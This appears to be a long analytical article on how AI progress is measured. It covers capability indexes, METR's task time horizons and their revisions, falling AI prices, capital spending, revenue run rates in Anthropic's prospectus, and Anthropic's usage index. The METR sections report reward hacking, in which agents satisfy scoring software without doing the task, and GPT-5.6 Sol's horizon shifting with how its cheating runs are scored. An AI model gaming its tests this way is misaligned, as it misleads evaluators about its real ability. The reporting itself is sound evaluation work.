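The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is simpler. The company tests each model on a fixed set of benchmarks and takes a weighted average of the scores. Readers can see how much each test contributes, and the company doesn't need to estimate difficulty or choose a curve. But the average depends on which tests are in the set. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a newer one, its average is 70 with equal weights. If the company replaces the old test with a harder one on which the model scores 30%, the average falls to 40,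 although the model has not changed.

The ECI can add the harder test without this drop because the analysts estimate its difficulty and account for it. Keeping a weighted average comparable over time requires running the old models on the new set too, which Artificial Analysis did not do for version 5. Zvi's *AI #192* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

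GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same ECI score, but Zvi reports that Astra is three points behind on the Intelligence Index. The two indexes use different tests and weights, so a three-point lead on one of them doesn't establish that a model is better in general. The Intelligence Index score of 65 also can't be compared with scores from version 4 of that index, because part of the difference would come from the new tests.

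## Measuring the length of tasks AI agents can finish

METR measures capability in working time, which readers can compare with their own jobs, whereas Epoch AI's capability points have no meaning outside its own index. METR publishes two time horizons for each model, which are the task lengths at which it predicts the model will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

### From tasks to a curve

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. SWAA provides 66 short software tasks, which may take a person only seconds. HCAST adds 157 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench adds five machine learning problems in which the agent has to optimise a result. No task takes a person more than 30 hours.

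Each task must make sense without outside background, have a result that software can check, and be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex program is much harder to divide, because each fix exposes the next fault.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so two and eight hours give four hours, while the ordinary average is five. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.

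Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, thinks that different conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average would raise the average task length by about 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for unrelated reasons, and counting them would make tasks look longer. Timing top engineers at AI companies would make tasks look shorter, because they would finish faster than METR's contractors.

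The model then needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. The current number of runs per task is six, though METR's analysts described eight as typical in March 2026. Each run either passes or fails.

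Some runs pass through reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to choose which runs humans review. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The software fits *h* and *β* to the passes and failures. The curve has the same shape as the ones in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten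 to twenty.

Similar tasks belong to the same family, and METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.59. With that slope, the predicted success rate is 91% for a 15-minute task, 60% for a six-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task, which is longer than any in the suite.

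METR calculates its 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from the real ones and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore show how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but they don't account for errors in the task lengths.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

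The hours also reflect a newcomer's pace, since METR compares its contractors to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced employee could do the same job faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a normal day's work for that employee.

Horizons vary with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

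A model's 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks a manager can hand over to it. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

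Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret. Most projects of that length require people to work together, but every METR task is self-contained. No METR task includes feedback from a manager, so the tests cannot distinguish an AI that could finish a three-year project under supervision from one that could do it alone.

### The revisions of January and March 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its original suite of 170 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had tested and left out the rest because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier when they came out.

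| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | January 2026 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any new model releases. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Switching the evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect had less effect than changing the tasks. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while on the new tasks it was 116 and 119.

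METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for strong models less uncertain. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

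The March correction removed a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, from METR's software. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the length of the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table still include the error.

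### The ceiling near 16 hours

METR can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails enough of the tasks. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR would have to build much longer ones. That month, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. David Rein of METR emphasised on Twitter how noisy the estimate was.

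On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are longer than that, so the height of the curve beyond 16 hours depends mostly on its assumed shape and a handful of results.

METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A forecaster who picks one of these figures is mostly choosing how to score cheating. Counting cheating as failure lowers the success curve, so the curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. When cheating counts as success, the curve may still be above 50% at the longest tasks in the suite, and METR then has to extrapolate to longer ones. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings,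 or about 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

METR's analysts tested other choices on Claude Opus 4.6 and found smaller effects. The second row of the table uses artificial data, in which they changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
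| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because better results led to a shorter horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and fits the long tasks better. The analysts also tried other curves, some of which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. These shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When the analysts hid some tasks and predicted their results from the others, the most accurate method gave every model the same slope.

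The third row adjusts for errors in human times. METR's analysts estimate that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to include some overestimation, since a task can rank near the top because it is long or because its time was greatly overestimated. To estimate the effect, the analysts added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon grew and extrapolated back to zero error. They can't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

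All of these results are within METR's published interval. But the drop from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes equals about five months of progress, so the choice of analysis can change which of two models released a few months apart ranks higher.

Kwa defends the measure by arguing that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon. Horizons in the series differ by a factor of thousands, so an error that is large for one model is small compared with that range. METR's January figures rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. If the second figure were twice the true value, there would still have been 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 18% longer.

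This argument is weaker for recent trends. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed six months later at about 12 hours. If these figures are right, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is half that, it doubled every eight months. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

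### The November 2026 update

Early on, a METR employee wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the evaluation team might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of 2026. The employee also no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by then.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results from a harder suite of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues describe along with a new index, the MCI. Some of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

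A 40-hour work week is 3.3 times as long as the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of about 1.7 doublings. At the new rate, that takes just over six months, which is roughly the time between the two models. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although METR measured the two models with different tasks and the starting figure is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The doubling time has varied with the task suite and the starting year. The last column of the table converts each doubling time to yearly growth.

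| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times |
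| METR, November 2026, as reported by The Information | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The UK AI Security Institute calculated its figure separately for METR's 80% horizon, so the figure is a check on the arithmetic more than on the measurements. The estimates that start in 2024 show the fastest growth but are based on the fewest models. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report had already suggested, from only six data points, that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. The November figure is within that range, which makes it less likely that the early sign was a fluke.

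METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, where software can't easily check the quality of the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Other accounts use the milder phrase "borderline-useful", which could describe the same result if the scale had a grade just below useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

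The models may have done worse on these tasks than on coding because the tasks lack the automatic checks that reinforcement learning relies on. An automated AI researcher would need to do both kinds of task well, because choosing a research question and designing an experiment seldom produce an answer that can be checked quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations were a welcome change. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought much more work was needed.

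### Are the tasks too easy or too tidy?

METR's critics mostly argue that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and METR partly agrees. For the 2025 paper, researchers rated the tasks on 16 properties that might make real work harder, such as unfamiliar situations, limited resources or real-time coordination. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *the length of horizons*, one commenter replied that these experiments didn't address the main concern. Comparing tidier and messier tasks is useful, but software still has to be able to score even the messiest task in the suite. In a later study, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

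Human working time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, whose prices should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success on it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Records from inside AI companies are a more direct test. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% on those lasting four to eight hours. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier, predicts about 70% on three-hour tasks and 60% on six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, but had only a 25% success rate at writing code for running finished models.

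In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The horizons he predicts from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests.

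Part of the gap comes from METR's use of contractors to time its tasks. Naam reports that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Messier tasks could account for that, but so could errors in the predictions, since Naam derives them from a general capability score and not from METR's tests. The data are still strong evidence that METR's hours don't translate directly into hours saved in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about the growth rate, because they cover only a few months.

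Some critics also think developers can easily train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the range that mattered for the leading models. Most were machine learning problems or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could buy similar tasks to use as training data, and solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. The paper doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their place on the chart. But companies have good commercial reasons to train for the same skills, so progress on the chart may be faster than progress in work they don't train for.

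Kwa concedes much of this. Any task that software can grade can also become training material, and he thinks METR will struggle to write more realistic tasks than the companies do. To limit the problem, METR keeps about 85% of the suite private. Removing the public tasks makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it cuts that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, in which case five of the 228 tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

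Other critics think the test may underestimate models because METR uses standard scaffolds with only small changes. METR responds that it chooses the scaffold for each model after trials on the development tasks, and that the options include the developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex. Still, the comparison of Vivaria and Inspect found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one than in the other on the same tasks. In February 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a computer. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured horizons. However, the results were not perfect, the projects had unusually precise specifications, and the agents could test their own work at every step.

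## Tracking prices, spending and revenue

METR and Epoch AI measure what the best models can do, almost regardless of what they cost to run. Other series estimate how fast a given capability gets cheaper, how much companies invest in computing and how much customers pay those companies.

### Building a price trend

Developers usually charge business customers by the token, so the simplest price series uses dollars per million tokens. An average of all posted prices would change little, because developers keep replacing old models with better ones at similar prices. Trackers therefore choose a fixed level of performance, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and fit a line to the logarithm of those prices.

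Epoch AI did this for six measures of performance, with prices up to February 2025. One of its fixed levels is 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3.5 had that score when it was released. The table lists the models that successively lowered the price of reaching this level.

| Date | Cheapest model at 64.8% or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
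| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The first and last prices are 1.84 years apart, which gives

yearly fall = (20 ÷ 0.07)^(1/1.84) ≈ 22 times

Epoch AI's line, fitted to all seven prices, falls only about 16-fold a year. It starts near $10, half the actual price, because a straight line cannot fit the tenfold cut that came early, in March 2023.

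Epoch AI fitted 21 such lines, which show prices falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of about 50. The fastest rates come from short series that began in 2024. The series for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, has only four models, released between May and December 2024. The lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 60-fold in seven months. The annual rate of nearly 900-fold assumes that prices kept falling at that pace for another five months. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last.

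### Why the rates differ

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer because models differ in how many tokens they use. A reasoning model with half the per-token price of another model costs five times as much per question if it generates ten times as many tokens. Researchers have therefore started to track the cost of running a whole benchmark.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT's FutureTech group, combined data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

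Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023, or about 47% a quarter (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). The estimate compares prices across models, reasoning settings and token limits. As an example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that an o3 model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and that just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026), a post on Tabarrok's economics blog, repeats the example and puts the fall at roughly 725-fold.

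That example is much steeper than the average, at more than 80-fold a year, partly because a capability gets cheaper fastest when it is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Epoch AI's data the cost of a record score falls about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, which is equivalent to 75-fold and less than fivefold a year. A tracker that mostly follows recent records will therefore show a much faster decline than one that follows old ones. Costs also fell faster in mathematics, at 50 to 52% a quarter, than in games and puzzles, at 39 to 43%.

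The comparison with older technologies is weaker than the estimate. Roodman and Bye describe a 13-fold yearly fall over the past five years. But Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data begin in 2023, and that the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation that also draws on outside research. Developers also train models for well-known benchmarks. If a cheap model scores well on GPQA Diamond but does worse than the older model on real scientific questions, the measured price has fallen faster than the price of useful work.

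Statistical agencies have a different method for products that keep improving. A hedonic index estimates how much customers pay for quality and removes that part from the price change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied it to 21,024 posted prices, using a capability score that he estimated from many benchmarks. The equation is

log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

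where *β* is the price of extra capability and the month effects trace what happens to prices when capability stays the same.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10 to 59%. Individual models' prices fell only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Almost all of the index's fall came when new models were released, and half of it came in February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

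A 40% annual fall means prices drop by a factor of 1.7 a year, compared with Epoch AI's factor of 13. One difference is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest option. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the lowest price among Zhu's more capable models fell only 37% a year. His index also uses list prices per token, so it leaves out discounts and any saving from models that need fewer tokens to answer the same question.

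Zhu's result depends heavily on his capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 59% to 32% in the version that ignores errors in the capability scores. A price index depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their ranking, and so does a trend line drawn through the Epoch Capabilities Index.

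Zhu also tried to calculate the price per completed task, but the data do not show whether it rose or fell. He estimated that it rose 36% a year starting in April 2025, more than doubled each year starting in September 2025 with a shorter comparison window, and fell 38% a year starting in March 2026 with a longer window. All the intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so they do not test the 13-fold estimate either. He withdrew a per-task result that he had reported in the first version of the paper.

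The choice of months also affected the per-token index. Zhu's first version showed a faster decline and ended in August 2026, the only month for which he used live web pages instead of archived ones. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models by price tier instead of performance and found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Sorting by price can hide part of the fall in prices, because a strong model that becomes cheap enough drops into a lower tier.

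| Series | What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest token price | Benchmark score | 9 to 900 times, median about 50 |
| Roodman, cheapest cost per question | Benchmark score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of performance | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Du, token price | Price tier | 1.9 times (economy), 1.6 times (mid-tier) |
| Zhu, list price per token | Estimated capability | 1.7 times, or 1.4 to 2.4 with other choices |
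| Zhu, price per completed task | Estimated capability | No clear direction |

The cost-per-question series are the most relevant for forecasting when today's best performance will be affordable. They are a poor guide to what companies will spend, because customers keep moving to newer models and longer tasks.

### Adding up capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. Listed companies report it every quarter in their cash flow statements, usually as purchases of property and equipment, and trackers add up the figures for the largest buyers. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

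The companies' accounts are reliable but don't list AI spending separately. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all five companies buy offices, land and servers for ordinary cloud customers. The share spent on AI therefore has to be estimated, even when the total is exact to the million.

Leases make capex totals harder to compare. When a company leases servers for most of their useful life, it often gets the equipment without an upfront cash payment, so cash capex excludes much of the purchase. Microsoft usually quotes a figure that includes such leases, while Amazon quotes cash purchases. Companies also have different financial years. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a tracker has to regroup their quarters to publish a total for calendar 2026.

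Adding AI developers' computing bills to an industry total that already includes cloud providers' capex would count many chips twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, it records an operating cost, but Google has already recorded the chips as capex. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A tracker can use that figure to study Anthropic, but most of it does not belong in the industry total.

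Headlines often confuse planned spending with actual spending. Executives announce a capex forecast for the year, often as a range, and revise it as the year goes on. News reports then compare the forecast with the previous year's actual spending. The final figure appears only in the accounts, after the year ends.

Long contracts create a larger gap between commitments and annual spending. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up Anthropic's disclosed computing contracts and gets roughly $637 billion. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even at the third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, the contracts would last sixteen years. Some set a maximum rather than a fixed amount, and the Google contract runs to 2033. The contracts suggest how much Anthropic expects to grow, but a tracker that counted them as 2026 spending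 would overstate it more than tenfold.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of individual data centers at $38 billion per gigawatt. These estimates can't be used to confirm a capital expenditure total because they don't come from any company's accounts.

### What a run rate is

Private companies do not have to publish accounts, so trackers of AI revenue mostly collect run rates. A common definition is

run rate = revenue in the latest month × 12

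A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion over the past year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is a better guide to its current size than last year's revenue, but it is easy to mistake for money the company has already earned.

The figures usually come out when a company raises money, or when a reporter cites unnamed people who have seen internal documents. Both the company and the unnamed people can have a reason to make growth look good. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that run rate is not part of US accounting rules and that companies define it differently. Some scale up recent revenue and others scale up bookings, which are orders that customers may not have used yet.

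Sales through cloud providers also make AI developers' revenues hard to compare. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider's marketplace and the provider keeps $20, a company that reports gross revenue records $100, while one that reports net revenue records $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its headline figures compared with companies that report net. The accounting method can therefore change how a chart ranks AI developers by revenue, even when customers paid the same amounts.

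### Checking run rates against Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus (Form S-1) for its planned stock-market listing, which gave outsiders a chance to check its run rates. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.73 billion for the first. Auditors check the full-year accounts in a US prospectus, but half-year figures are normally not fully audited.

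The table compares the run rates that Futurum Group and Augment recorded to the revenue Anthropic booked around the same time, scaled up to a year.

| Date of run rate | Run rate | Booked revenue, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $6.8 billion (second half of 2025) |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $18.9 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $46.2 billion (second quarter of 2026) |

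The three run rates fit the booked revenue well and give no sign that Anthropic exaggerated. The first should be higher than the booked figure because it describes the end of a period of rapid revenue growth. The May figure almost matches the second quarter. February's was too low, most likely because it described an earlier month or because sales jumped in March.

Mistaking a run rate for annual revenue would have been a much larger error. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about half its run rate at the end of that year. In the twelve months to June 2026, its revenue was $19.7 billion, 42% of the $47 billion run rate announced in May.

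Leaked figures were also fairly accurate. Augment cites reports that Anthropic had projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. In the prospectus, revenue was 6% higher and profit was $974 million. According to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the filing also confirmed a series of Reuters exclusives about its contents. These examples all come from one company that was preparing to publish its accounts, so they are weaker evidence about leaks from companies that are not.

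Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank in its prospectus, so readers cannot compare it with revenue for the same month. Most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. If one of them cut its use, the run rate could fall within weeks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, which a trend line through the three run rates would not have shown.

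Reported losses, like revenue, can be misread. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose. The operating loss was only $693 million, on operating costs of about $17 billion, so recording the net loss as money spent on AI would overstate the company's costs almost fivefold.

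### Epoch AI's company data

Epoch AI collects figures on AI companies' revenue, compute spending and staff numbers, and publishes analyses of them. In one analysis, it estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The Anthropic estimate is consistent with the company's spending, which rose from $433 million in 2023 to about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is a 92-fold rise in slightly more than three years, or a little over fourfold a year.

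Comparisons that use revenue are less reliable. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The estimates for the two developers appear to use annualized revenue, while public companies normally report revenue for a full year. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that difference alone can more than double revenue per employee. Anthropic may still rank first on booked revenue, but its lead would be much smaller.

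## Usage indexes published by developers

Revenue figures show how much customers pay AI developers, but not what they use the models for. Some developers publish statistics on this from their conversation logs. Anthropic has published six editions of the Anthropic Economic Index since early 2025, the latest in June 2026. In mid-November, the last update to its dashboard was still dated 26 June.

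### From a conversation to a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the first edition. The researchers used Clio, a tool that has Claude read conversations and gives analysts only aggregate results. The main sample was one million conversations held on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, between 16 and 23 December 2024.

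A small Claude model first selected the conversations that might involve an occupational task. Claude then matched these to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. O*NET has almost 20,000 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so Claude first sorted them into a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below and the individual tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude picked the best fit at each level until it reached a single task.

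To protect privacy, the analysts dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. They divided each remaining task's conversations equally among the occupations that share it. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest share, 37.2% of conversations, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3%.

These shares do not show who the users are. If someone asks Claude for a personal diet plan, the conversation counts as a dietitian's task. Handa and colleagues found that about 23% of the conversations that remained after screening had nothing to do with work, and most of those still matched an occupational task.

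The index also reports the share of occupations that use Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks, which was 36% in the first edition and 49% in the March 2026 edition. But the later figure is cumulative, so a task counts if it has appeared in any sample so far. A cumulative figure can't fall, and each new sample gives rare tasks another chance to pass the threshold of 15 conversations. The increase therefore overstates how much AI use spread between the two editions.

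### Automation, augmentation and classifier error

Claude also sorts conversations by how people work with it. The automation types are directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, and feedback loops, in which the user mostly passes results such as error messages back to Claude. The augmentation types are improving a piece of work with Claude, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to check work. In the first edition, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation.

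The line between automation and augmentation is thin. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classifies a user asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual as a feedback loop, which counts as automation. In the 2025 paper, a user asking for a marketing strategy and then for concrete metrics is an example of working together, which counts as augmentation.

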